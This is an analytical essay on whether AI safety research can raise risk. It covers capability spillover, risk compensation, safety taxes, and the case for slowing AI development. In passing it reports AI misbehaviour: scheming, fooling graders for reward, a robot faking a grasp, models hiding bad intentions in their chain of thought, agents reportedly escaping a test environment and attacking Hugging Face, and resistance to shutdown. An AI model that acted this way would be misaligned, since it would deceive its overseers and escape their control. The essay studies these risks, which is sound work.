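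The defender replied that such examples are exceptions. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improves performance on many kinds of tasks, as does the initial training on enormous amounts of varied text. Smaller-scale training on one type of task usually does not. Capability researchers often tell the defender that a proposed philosophy dataset is too different from what people use models for to help much.

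The critic also saw a contradiction in the other side's position. Its supporters seem to believe that conceptual reasoning is easy to improve, that it overlaps with general capability, and that companies have already found all the easy improvements in general capability. If the first two claims are true, the third looks doubtful. The defender answered with the example of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. An Ainu speaker could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making it much better at doing so in English, even though the two skills overlap heavily.

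Similarly, while the team was writing its decision-theory questions, older Claude models sometimes recommended an action on the grounds that 0 is greater than 1. The defender did not remember them making this mistake in other mathematical contexts. A small amount of training could probably teach a model to apply its existing arithmetic to decision theory without improving its arithmetic elsewhere. This is a convincing example of a narrow improvement, but it comes from older models. As models get better at using what they already know, the weaknesses that remain may be more general, and fixing them may have more spillover.

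The defender also denied that training on philosophy is a good way to make AI more creative at research. In mathematics, a company can generate a billion attempts and reward the one that contains a brilliant new idea, because a checker can recognise a correct solution. In philosophy, nobody could reliably find that one attempt, and the training would be more likely to reward confused answers that impressed the grader. Another commenter doubted that an AI that reasoned as well as a human philosopher would discover anything as important as the attention mechanism, a central component of modern language models.

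Both sides largely agree about general training methods. The defender accepts that these tend to work across many subjects, and so prefers to write tests, adapt existing methods to philosophy, and collect data such as recordings of philosophers discussing consciousness. This avoids much of the critic's concern about copying, since a company that wants better AI researchers has little use for such recordings.

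### Skill and trust

The critic's other main argument is that a lack of trust limits AI's usefulness for safety more than a lack of skill does. Before people can hand alignment research over to an AI system, it has to be good at the research and they have to trust it. Skill will probably come with general progress. Trust is harder, because developers still cannot reliably prevent models from flattering users or being dishonest, and more capable models may have worse problems. It is also hard to check whether an AI system's alignment work is sound. The critic would rather study these problems directly, for instance by working on models' ability to recognise when someone is testing them.

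According to the defender, current models are already trustworthy enough for extra skill to be useful. Claude Opus 5.5 is much more helpful than Opus 4.1 in experimental alignment research, and ordinary capability work can bring similar gains. The defender expects the same for conceptual research, as long as models remain about as well aligned as they are now. Some work on trust, such as making it harder for a model to earn rewards by fooling the AI that grades its answers, also resembles ordinary capability work.

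Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides imagine different uses of AI. The defender has the better argument when a person reads an AI system's critique and decides whether to accept it, because a more skilful system is then useful even if it is not fully trustworthy. The critic has the better argument when people let AI systems run alignment research with little supervision, since a skilful but untrustworthy system could then do great harm.

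They also disagree about politics. Wei Dai has suggested making AI better at strategy so that it could help arrange a pause in AI development. The critic objects that AI companies will have the best models and the most computing power, and so would benefit most from AI that is good at lobbying. The defender would instead train AI to judge whether a pause is needed, which should help whichever side is right. This would work only if decision-makers listened to the AI's answer.

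### Skills that would help an AI system take over

The defender thinks a different kind of spillover is more serious. Some skills would help an AI system seize power but are far from anything companies deliberately train. One is finding flaws in the safeguards meant to contain it. Few people work on these skills, so outsiders could improve them a lot by accident. Opportunity cost therefore counts against safety researchers here, because neglect makes their mistakes more harmful as well as their help more valuable.

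williawa (2026), in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning*, develops this concern. Today's AI systems are already somewhat misaligned, williawa argues, and weak conceptual reasoning is a large part of what stops them from scheming, which means pretending to cooperate while secretly pursuing other goals. Better conceptual reasoning could turn a collection of bad tendencies into a consistent goal with a plan behind it. If this happened earlier relative to other capabilities, people would also get less useful work out of AI on narrower tasks before it became dangerous.

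Supporters of the Redwood approach had considered this. In a passage that williawa quotes, they call scheming "a much more important downside than the effect on timelines" but expect conceptual reasoning to speed up safety research more than it speeds up scheming. Researchers could partly test both sides' forecasts by training a model on conceptual reasoning and checking whether it becomes more deceptive as it becomes more useful for safety research, although a model that is good at scheming might hide the change.

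### What would change their minds

The critic is not certain that building these skills does more harm than good, but thinks it takes unnecessary risks when other safety work looks equally promising. The critic's view would shift if there were examples of improving a narrow skill in a language model with a method that nobody could reuse for other skills. The Ainu example fits but is hypothetical, and the arithmetic example comes close but doesn't show that a whole field of reasoning can improve separately.

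Evidence that training transfers more widely would not change the defender's mind much, because companies already work so hard on general skills. The defender's case is more vulnerable to objections about scheming, because it depends on conceptual reasoning helping safety research more than it helps an AI system deceive people. For ordinary safety work, the researcher who proposed multiplying A, B and C suggested testing whether the relative spillover is closer to 10% or to 1,000%.

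## The case that safety research can raise risk

Safety research that doesn't advance capabilities could still raise risk, depending on how people respond to it. If a system seems safer, developers may release it sooner and people may use it more. Careful companies may adopt expensive safeguards and lose ground to careless ones. Better alignment also helps whoever controls a system, including people who want to do harm.

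*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) advises governments and foundations on how to fund alignment work without making things worse. It treats spillover as part of the "relative progress problem", which arises when alignment work advances capabilities more than safeguards. Some of the problem is unrelated to technical results. Researchers may present capability work as safety work to get funding, and warnings about how powerful AI could become may encourage people to build it. Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI were founded partly out of concern about the risks. Guest and colleagues still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if funders take precautions.

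### More use of safer systems

In 1975, Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, a response called risk compensation. Suppose that research halves the average harm per use of an AI system, and people respond by using it more. If use grows by half, total harm still falls by a quarter. If use doubles, total harm stays the same, and if use triples, it rises by half. The benefits of extra use may justify some ordinary harm, but they are much less likely to justify a higher chance of an irreversible catastrophe.

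Anthropic's release of its Mythos models in 2026 shows how safeguards can lead to wider use. In April, the company announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. It gave access to only about 200 organisations, according to Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability* (2026). Anthropic then considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release. Less than three months later, it released a public version, Claude Fable 5, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. The company explained that its improved safeguards were "now robust enough for a general release".

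Going from 200 organisations to the general public far more than doubles use, so the safeguards would have to prevent nearly all misuse to keep total misuse from rising. However, Anthropic could not have kept such capabilities scarce for long, since other developers were only months behind. The research looks much better when it is compared, as it fairly should be, with a world in which the public soon gets a similar model with weaker safeguards.

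Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to profit from releasing it but not safe enough for society to benefit. Suppose a release would earn the developer $10 billion and a catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion. The developer gains on average if the chance of catastrophe is below 20%. If the release is worth $20 billion to society and a catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, society gains on average only if the chance is below 2%. Research that cuts the chance from 30% to 10% would therefore lead the developer to release a system that harms society on average. Further research that cuts it to 1% would make the release worthwhile for society.

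A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a robot to grasp objects by having people judge it on camera. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it. Safety training may similarly hide a problem without solving it. Guest and colleagues suggest that the world may have benefited because Microsoft did not train its Bing chatbot more thoroughly in 2023. The chatbot's strange and hostile behaviour did little damage and made many people aware of alignment problems, while the available fix might not have worked on more capable systems.

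### When extra use outweighs the gain in safety

*Notes on risk compensation*, a post on the EA Forum, uses a simple model to show that safety work can do more harm than good even if a developer is rational and knows the risks. The developer chooses how capable a system to deploy, C, after other people have done an amount of safety work, S. It tries to maximise:

expected value = e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

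The first factor is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which falls with capability and rises with safety work. The second is the value of the outcome if there is no catastrophe. It includes k, the value of life without the system compared with a catastrophe. The developer's best choice is C = S − k, or no deployment if S is less than k. Safety work makes each unit of capability less risky, so the developer deploys more of it. The table shows the results when k is 1, first with no limit on useful capability and then with a limit of 3, above which more capability would not benefit the developer even if it were perfectly safe.

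| Safety work | Capability, no limit | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Capability, limit of 3 | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 7 | 42% | 3 | 69% |
| 16 | 15 | 39% | 3 | 83% |

Aviation followed the pattern in the last two columns. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Once flying was common, though, further safety improvements made each flight much less likely to crash without encouraging pilots to be much more reckless.

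The effect therefore depends on how much developers are holding back for safety. A commenter on the post doubted that they were, in which case safety work cannot make them less cautious. The author mostly agreed, but expected this to change once systems offered both enormous benefits and risks. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos suggests that the change has begun.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a similar model with several competing companies. Competition can cancel all the benefits of a safety breakthrough, even if every company knows how to use it. Small improvements help most when companies are already pushing performance as far as they can. In some versions of the model, a breakthrough raises total risk, but Modeling Cooperation considers this "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires quite restrictive assumptions.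 *Notes on risk compensation* also predicts that safety gains will be only partly offset in most cases, since safety efforts usually do seem to work when people measure them.

### Careful companies falling behind

A 2026 post on the EA Forum, *Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy*, argues that safety research can put the wrong companies in the lead. ("P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) The post has four premises:

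- Labs with more capable AI improve it faster.
- Careful labs advance more slowly than reckless ones.
- Reckless labs are more likely to cause a catastrophe.
- Without much stronger advocacy and policy work, careful labs will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers develop.

Suppose two labs each need 12 months to develop a new generation of models, and the careful one adopts safeguards that add 2 months. By the fifth generation, it is 10 months behind. According to the post, the gap would widen as investors move their money to the leader and the leader's models help build their successors. The less careful lab would then build the most powerful systems. With less safety research, the careful lab would have fewer time-consuming safeguards to adopt and might stay in the lead. The post favors strong safety research that governments require every lab to apply.

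Some evidence suggests that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players' unsafe choices depended more on the state of the race than on the level of risk or their own attitudes to risk. So a careful lab might also abandon its safeguards if it fell behind, although executives may not behave like players in a simple game.

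The P(doom) post describes the second premise as perhaps the weakest. Its main example of a cautious lab is Anthropic, which the US government had designated a supply chain risk, preventing federal contractors from using its products. But in June 2026, after Anthropic had withheld its best model from the public for two months, Dawn reported that the company was worth $965 billion, more than OpenAI. Anthropic remained among the leaders despite its caution, though it might have grown faster without it.

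### Alignment to people who mean harm

An aligned system does what someone wants, and that person may have bad intentions. Guest and colleagues call this the bad principal problem, where the principal is whoever the system is aligned with. A totalitarian government, for example, could use aligned AI for mass surveillance with less danger that the system would malfunction or disobey.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) considers misuse by users and by designers separately. Training a model to be helpful makes it more useful to malicious users, so developers also train it to refuse harmful requests. After OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to be helpful, but before it trained the model to refuse, a tester posing as an opponent of AI received suggestions to assassinate named leaders of the field. Refusal training gives some protection against malicious users, but none against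 a designer who wants the harmful behaviour, because the designer can retrain the model. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can do the same. In 2023, removing most of a language model's safety training took a few hundred dollars and an ordinary computer.

China already uses alignment methods for censorship, according to *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026). Its internet regulator reportedly requires developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse, about half of which concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The same technique stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb. However, a government can also censor AI by banning foreign models, as China does, so better alignment methods may add only a little to its power. Ball and Hackemann do not want alignment research to stop.

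Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that research on robustness, which makes a model's behaviour more stable when it faces unusual inputs or attacks, is less likely to increase misuse. They are right about malicious users, who rely on tricking the model. But robustness protects whatever behaviour the designer chose, so it would also help a censor. Ball and Hackemann mention the view that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's restrictions, are a kind of insurance for people under repressive governments.

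### Predicting who will use the results

Some researchers conclude that no technical advance in AI safety is safe in itself. Obedient AI can help someone build an unsafe system, tools for understanding a model's inner workings can help companies develop the next model faster, and a truthful model will give true answers to someone with a dangerous project. On this view, researchers need a realistic picture of who will use their work, and how, before they can claim that it helps.

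A method that makes AI follow written rules more closely could help a company stop its AI from assisting with biological weapons, but it could also help a government suppress criticism. The method's value depends on how likely each is to adopt it and what each would do without it. If the government can already block most criticism with keyword filters but the company has no reliable way to block such assistance, the method benefits the company much more. The possibility of misuse is a good reason to examine likely users before starting a project, but it does not show that safety research is harmful on the whole, and it applies to capability research at least as strongly.

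### The safety tax

Companies are more likely to adopt a safeguard voluntarily if its safety tax is low. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* describes two extremes. If there is no tax, a company has no reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the other extreme, making a system safe destroys all of its performance. According to the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry, Paul Christiano distinguishes between getting developers to accept the tax, for instance through persuasion or coordination, and reducing it through research.

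Some proposed safeguards make AI agents perform much worse. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses training agents not to prefer longer lives to shorter ones, so that they don't resist shutdown. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game, or press a button that extends the game and collect 10. An ordinary agent learns to press the button. An agent trained this way presses it only half the time and collects 5.5 coins on average. The more coins the longer game offers, the more this agent gives up.

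Safety training seems to reduce language models' capabilities much less, and the loss is probably shrinking. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the loss in reasoning ability to training a model to imitate whole responses it did not write. Its method instead corrects the model's own responses, mainly at the points that matter for safety. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to a model's initial training data, which requires no new algorithms and has only a marginal effect on general capabilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, concludes that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that usefulness must suffer.

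When Fable 5's filters detect a prompt about cyber security, biology or chemistry, a weaker model takes over. iTnews reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* that Anthropic expected this to happen in under 5% of sessions but admitted that the filters would catch some harmless prompts. A performance loss of this size evidently did not stop the company from adopting the safeguard, which allowed it to sell a model it had been holding back.

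### Safeguards that companies want anyway

The tax can also be negative, meaning that a technique makes AI both safer and more capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, a 2024 post by the company AE Studio, argues that researchers should look for such techniques because competition would push companies to adopt them. Its main example is RLHF. *Discovering alignment windfalls reduces AI risk* similarly argues that companies choose among the options they know about, so researchers can influence their choices by finding safer options that are also profitable.

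Commenters on AE Studio's post pointed out that RLHF combines several kinds of training. Teaching a model to follow instructions makes it more useful, but teaching it to refuse dangerous ones may make it slightly less useful, and a company could keep the first and drop the second. Another commenter added that safety work could improve products on average while a safe superhuman system remained harder to build than a dangerous one. The negative tax is therefore a convincing answer to the worry that careful companies will fall behind, at least for methods whose safety benefits a company cannot separate from the commercial ones. It does not prevent wider use, and may increase it by making the product better.

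Published safety findings can also benefit every lab. Even the most reckless lab might adopt enough of them to become safer than a typical lab would have been without them. Making reckless labs safer could matter more than helping labs that are already careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), which models competing developers, finds that subsidising the less safety-conscious developer is often better for safety, although the reverse can be true if one developer is much more careful than the rest.

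Companies also have their own reasons to avoid many failures. Microsoft withdrew its Tay chatbot in 2016 after users got it to post abusive messages, and few people would buy a household robot that occasionally injured children. Business customers may prefer safer labs because they fear data leaks. The P(doom) post accepts that such pressures could help careful labs, but argues that these customers' concerns may have little to do with existential risk, and that a misaligned AI might not reveal itself until it was too late. This argument is sound for rare catastrophes, where most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, but companies will still pay to prevent many everyday failures.

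### Which safety work is most exposed

Wider use is most likely to undo the benefits of safeguards when developers are holding a system back because it is dangerous. It is much less of a problem for safeguards on systems already in wide use, or for tests that reveal dangers nobody had noticed. Such tests give developers a reason to wait. They can also help companies agree on how large the risks are, which makes the most optimistic company less likely to go ahead alone.

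Competition mainly affects safeguards that are burdensome and optional, such as long testing before release or methods that make a system much less capable. It hardly affects methods that are easy to adopt or that improve the product. Operators with bad intentions gain most from methods that give fine control over a model's behaviour, including RLHF, Constitutional AI and training a system to accept correction, and least from work that only reveals what a model can do or whether it is deceptive.

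Evaluation therefore compares well with most other safety work, as long as people do not mistake a passed test for proof of safety. Its main weakness is that it can put careful labs at a competitive disadvantage, because they may delay a release over a bad result that a careless lab would ignore or never look for. Cheaper tests would reduce this disadvantage, but removing it would require rules that bind every lab.

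## The case for slowing capability first

Some researchers think that extra effort would reduce risk more by slowing capability than by speeding up safety research. They argue that much safety research helps only if developers can stop when it reveals a danger. Some of this research may also need years of thinking that more money and people cannot shorten.

### Safety progress, risk evaluation and restraint

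*Paths and waystations in AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) distinguishes an AI developer's capability frontier from its safety range. The capability frontier is the most powerful system the developer has built or released so far. The safety range extends up to the most powerful system it could build or release safely. Development is safe as long as the frontier stays within the range.

In this model, safety progress extends the range of capabilities that developers can handle safely, risk evaluation tracks both that range and the capability frontier, and capability restraint keeps the frontier inside the range. Restraint can come from a single lab's caution, limits on access to chips, agreements between rivals, or laws. Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation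 is a weak torch, and restraint is the ability to stand still until the slime is gone.

A leading lab can hold back on capabilities and use its lead to work on safety, but only while that lead lasts. It can also drop out of the race and publish safety research for others to use, although the remaining labs would still pose a danger. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, is fairly hopeful about national laws that would require a neutral regulator to approve each risky step. He is much less sure about restraint between countries.

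### Why safety research depends on restraint

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses this model to criticise the idea that a country should rush to build artificial general intelligence before its rivals. It gives two arguments that racing makes technical research less effective, even though people who favour racing often expect that research to keep the race safe.

The first argument is that discovering a system is dangerous does little good if nobody can stop its development or release. Tests for dangerous abilities, forecasts of AI progress and audits for hidden goals all lose much of their value without a way to stop. The same is true of AI control methods, which aim to get useful work safely from a system that may be misaligned. Most researchers admit that these methods work only up to some level of capability, so someone has to be able to stop development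 at that level.

Evaluations have some value even in a race. A lab that will not delay a model can still use a bad result to decide who gets access and what to monitor. Bad results may also create the political will to slow down, which Carlsmith considers the main thing missing. But a funder who pays for evaluations is partly betting that somebody will act on them.

The second argument is that slower progress gives AI systems more time to do safety research before the next level of capability arrives. Suppose a developer spends a year at each of three levels, and its AI systems do 1 unit of safety research a month at the first level, 2 at the second and 3 at the third. They will have done 72 units by the time the developer reaches the fourth level. If the developer moves twice as fast, they will have done only 36. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect competition to draw labour away from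 safety. If the share of AI labour working on safety halves too, the total falls to 18.

Slowing capability also gives people time to work on problems that alignment research would not solve. A government could use a perfectly obedient AI to dominate others, or attack a rival to stop it from building one. Preventing either takes treaties, laws and public debate, which better AI can speed up only a little. A year's delay is therefore worth more than the earlier example of arrival dates implied.

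The timing of a slowdown matters too. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety research dramatically but not capable enough to overpower humanity. If people can sustain restraint for only a few years, those years would probably achieve the most in the sweet spot. However, this argument could become an excuse to race now and promise to slow down later, when momentum would make that harder. Carlsmith accepts that such promises invite scepticism. Early restraint might also make later restraint easier, because governments would have practised working together. The sweet spot could also be too narrow to be useful, or might not exist.

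### Research that extra people cannot speed up

In the example of the three levels, a developer could make up for the lost time by assigning four times as many AI systems to safety, if the work divides easily among them. According to the argument from serial time, some of the most important work is hard to divide this way.

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance* (2013). He expected safe AI to require more mathematics and more insights that build on one another than unsafe AI, which people could assemble from many separate pieces. He also expected unsafe AI to gain more from computing power. He therefore thought slower economic growth would help safety, and wrote that he would rather have unsafe AI arrive by default in 2055 than in 2035.

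Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave a numerical example in *A note about differential technological development* (2022). Suppose that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into separate five-year projects, so 180 researchers could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years of continuous work, so the whole job takes at least 25 years however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, research that brings it forward by two years leads to failure because it leaves only 24 years for the long problems, even if the same research completes the other 900 person-years of work.

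Soares aimed this argument at researchers who say their work is good on balance because it advances alignment more than capability. He thought they were usually completing work that could be divided among many researchers, and that doing so took away years that the hardest problems needed. He counted theoretical work on how minds pursue goals among the hardest problems, and studies of how current models behave among the easier ones.

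This is a stronger argument for deliberate slowing than for avoiding small spillovers. Suppose the hardest safety work is equally likely to be finished at any time from ten years before dangerous AI arrives to ten years after. Delaying the AI by two years would raise the chance of finishing in time by 10 percentage points. Bringing it forward by 18 days, the upper estimate given earlier for accidental spillover when the system is five years away, would lower that chance by about a quarter of a percentage point. But a project that advances capability by months would do far more damage, and the cases that worried Soares were closer to this.

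There are good reasons to doubt that safety needs such a long chain of insights. One commenter on Soares's note objected that its examples came from mathematics and theory, while engineers can divide up most of their work, as rapid wartime advances suggest. Another replied that engineers need a well-specified problem, and that nobody yet knows what solving alignment would involve. A third suggested that people may not need a complete theory, because methods that work on slightly more capable systems could be enough if those systems then help develop the methods for their successors.

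*Economic growth and parallelization of work*, a reply to Yudkowsky, makes a different objection. If growth makes each researcher more productive, one person can do in sequence what would previously have taken several people, so growth should favour research that is hard to divide among people. The same reasoning applies to anything that lets one mind do more in a career, including AI. An AI system working ten times as fast as a human would take two and a half years on a problem that takes a human 25, if it can solve the problem. Yudkowsky's and Soares's posts came before AI systems could carry out research projects, so their figures for calendar time are probably too high for work those systems can do. Their argument still applies to work that needs human judgement or slow experiments.

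### Calls for a slower pace from inside the labs

By late 2026, senior people at the companies building frontier models were making parts of this case. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He published the essay on 6 September, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share minimum safety standards. He wants these standards to become mandatory for continued development, with outside auditors, governments or international bodies enforcing them.

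One of his reasons is that a safety method is becoming less effective. OpenAI relies heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The company tries not to train models on whether this reasoning looks good, so that the models have no direct incentive to hide bad intentions in it. But newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing any. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other AI systems, which OpenAI often has to supervise. In Carlsmith's terms, capability progress can weaken existing safeguards as well as move the frontier towards their limits. A pause would help preserve such a safeguard while researchers looked for a replacement.

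OpenAI has already slowed down briefly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company paused some training of its latest models after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Yet Pachocki also says that OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. His essay is good evidence that an insider considers the current pace dangerous, but weaker evidence that OpenAI will slow down for long while its rivals continue.

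If today's models pose little risk of catastrophe, that may be mainly because they are not yet capable of causing one. In that case, the safety margin will shrink as models improve unless better safeguards arrive first.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to gain time mainly by holding back other countries. In a 2024 essay that Carlsmith quotes, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies scale up quickly while blocking or delaying rivals' access to chips. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued for spending the time gained on making AI safer. This plan requires less trust between rivals than a treaty would, but the democracies would have to slow down once they had their lead, while their own companies were still competing with one another. Fudan University describes a later Anthropic report as a public call for a global pause in frontier development,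 because of concern that AI systems able to build their own successors could outpace governments.

Some forecasters outside the labs want a much longer delay. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan by Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen and four co-authors to spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps a decade, instead of a single year.

### Rivals who keep going

A careful country or company that slows down alone may let a careless one take the lead. Carlsmith gives an example in which one country would create a 50% risk of extinction by building superintelligence first, while its rival would create a 60% risk. If the rival is rushing anyway, the safer country has good reason to rush too.

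But suppose that the risk falls to 10% if neither rushes. A country that rushes while its rival waits adds 40 percentage points to the risk of its own destruction, which may well be worse than sharing power. Each side does best by matching the other, a situation that game theorists call a stag hunt. It is easier to escape than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by rushing no matter what the other does. In a stag hunt, each side may rush only because it expects the other to. The example works only if both governments believe in the danger. A government that does not would rush regardless and would see no reason to sign an agreement.

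Governments would also have to enforce an agreement. Advanced chips come from a few companies, and large data centres are hard to hide, but better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because fewer people would be working with fewer chips, though AI researchers could speed up progress again. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, but doubts it could do so for decades.

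Deciding when to resume would be difficult too. To judge whether a country's next system was safe, an international body would need to inspect its most secret methods, and inspectors might pass those methods to rivals. Countries could avoid this by merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose the rules on the rest, but either would concentrate power dangerously. Democracies that slowed down could also lose their lead over authoritarian states. These arguments are stronger against some forms of international restraint than against national safety rules, because a national regulator can approve a system without building or controlling it.

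### Sudden jumps and missing defences

A pause may also lead to a sudden jump in capability when it ends. Suppose that the largest training run anyone can afford doubles in size every year. If developers stop training larger models for three years while factories keep making chips, the first run after the pause could be eight times as large as the last one before. Society would have to adapt to the result all at once, and researchers would have missed the chance to study the systems in between. Opponents of a pause add that alignment researchers would be stuck with older models during it, and that capability research might move to countries with looser rules.

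The risk of a jump depends on how restraint ends. Carlsmith prefers letting developers move to each new level of capability once they meet set conditions, rather than a single pause followed by a renewed race. Limits on chip production would also leave less unused computing power. Neither would help much if an agreement collapsed suddenly.

Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people need them for defence. Models are becoming better than humans at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is only a short time to use the best ones to secure critical infrastructure. Later, defenders may need AI to stop rogue agents as they act, or to protect people from engineered diseases. Kahn calls this reasoning circular because the proposed answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI. The argument is sound if attackers will get better models whatever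 the leading labs do. But hospitals and power companies can start securing their systems with existing models, and slowing all frontier development would also slow the attackers.

### The cost of waiting

Even a perfectly enforced pause delays whatever good a safe superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases. Bostrom argued in 2026 that if such a system would greatly lengthen lives, people alive today should want only a short delay, perhaps a few years at most. This can be true even if the first superintelligence would have a 99% chance of killing everyone. The best length of delay depends on how quickly waiting reduces that chance compared with how many people die in the meantime.

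If a fraction d of people die each year and the risk from AI after t years of delay is r, a person's chance of surviving to benefit is:

chance of benefiting = (1 − d)^t × (1 − r)

The same formula works for humanity as a whole if d is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes. Suppose r starts at 20%, falls by 4 percentage points in the first year of delay, and falls by half as much each year after that. The table uses the yearly risks Carlsmith discusses and assumes that safe superintelligence would end them.

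| Yearly risk from other causes | What the risk is | Best length of delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | One person's death, by Bostrom's estimate | 1 year |
| 0.75% | One person's death, by Carlsmith's estimate | 3 years |
| 0.1% | Existential catastrophe, by Carlsmith's estimate | 6 years |

The delay is longest in the last row because future generations would lose little by waiting but everything in a catastrophe. Carlsmith gives their interests a lot of weight and expects at least a few years of delay to be worthwhile. But he warns against demanding near-certainty before development resumes, because pursuing the last small reductions in AI risk may do more harm than good. A pause in which nobody makes progress on safety fails this test in every row because r never falls.

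Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner made a more general argument for speed in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). If existing technologies carry some danger, standing still is unsafe. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, the chance of catastrophe over a thousand years is about 63%. In their economic model, the risk from each level of technology accumulates for as long as people stay at that level, so faster development reduces it. Growth also makes people richer and more willing to give up consumption for safety. With good policy, the yearly risk tends to rise and then fall, and faster growth makes the safer period come sooner.

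This argument is convincing against permanent stagnation but weaker against a few years' restraint on AI. Much of the danger comes with each new system, regardless of how long people use the old one, and governments may not spend on safety as wisely as the model assumes. The timescale also matters. In the EA Forum discussion *Existential risk and economic growth*, a reader of an earlier model noticed that its graphs covered hundreds of years, and that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred.

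### Whether restraint could replace safety research

MIRI's leaders went further than most supporters of restraint. They argued that people should stop trying to solve technical alignment for now, pause AI development, and find ways to make humans more intelligent, for instance by copying human minds into computers. Carlsmith thinks this would require a very long pause. Biological enhancement would probably take more than a decade, and he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulating a human brain.

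He supports serious efforts at restraint but opposes giving up alignment research, because a pause of only a few years is useful mainly for the safety work people do during it. Funders should also consider how likely a slowdown is when choosing which safety research to support. Evaluations and long theoretical projects are worth much more if a slowdown is likely. If the race is likely to continue, funders should favour safeguards that developers can adopt quickly and without pausing development.

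## How neglected safety research is, and what an extra researcher adds

Safety research is much smaller than capability research by every available measure, although estimates of its size vary widely. But it is growing fast, which reduces the value of each additional researcher.

### People

In September 2025, about 620 people worked full-time on technical safety at 68 organisations, including companies, universities and non-profits. In 2022 there were about 300. Roughly 500 more people worked on policy, governance and advocacy in 2025. These are estimates by one researcher, who searched for safety organisations and looked at their websites. They leave out people who do safety research at organisations that don't describe their work that way, and they are too low for some listed organisations. For example, they include 10 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, but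 a member of the centre counted about 18.

The same estimates include 25 people at OpenAI. But about 200 people there work on safety, according to Lopatto and Field's (2026) reporting on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The larger figure covers teams that build guardrails, test models, write the rules for their behaviour and investigate problems. Someone worried about AI escaping human control might leave many of these people out of the count, while someone worried about criminals misusing AI would include most of them.

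Capability researchers are even harder to count, because almost anyone in machine learning could qualify. Publications make it easier to compare the two fields.

### Publications

ICLR and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted 11,979 papers in 2026, and 999 of them (8.3%) were about safety. In 2019, the share was 0.3% across these two conferences and a third, NeurIPS. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract, putting work on fairness and truthfulness in separate categories. These figures leave out a lot of safety research that appears only in preprints and blog posts.

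The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University uses a much broader definition of safety. Its *AI safety* page counts 11,829 English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024 with an American author, or 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* puts research on AI in medicine at nearly 200,000 articles, or about 10% of all AI research. That implies a total of about 2 million AI articles, of which safety made up about 3%. *Still a drop in the bucket*, also from ETO, had put safety's share at about 2% for 2018 to 2023.

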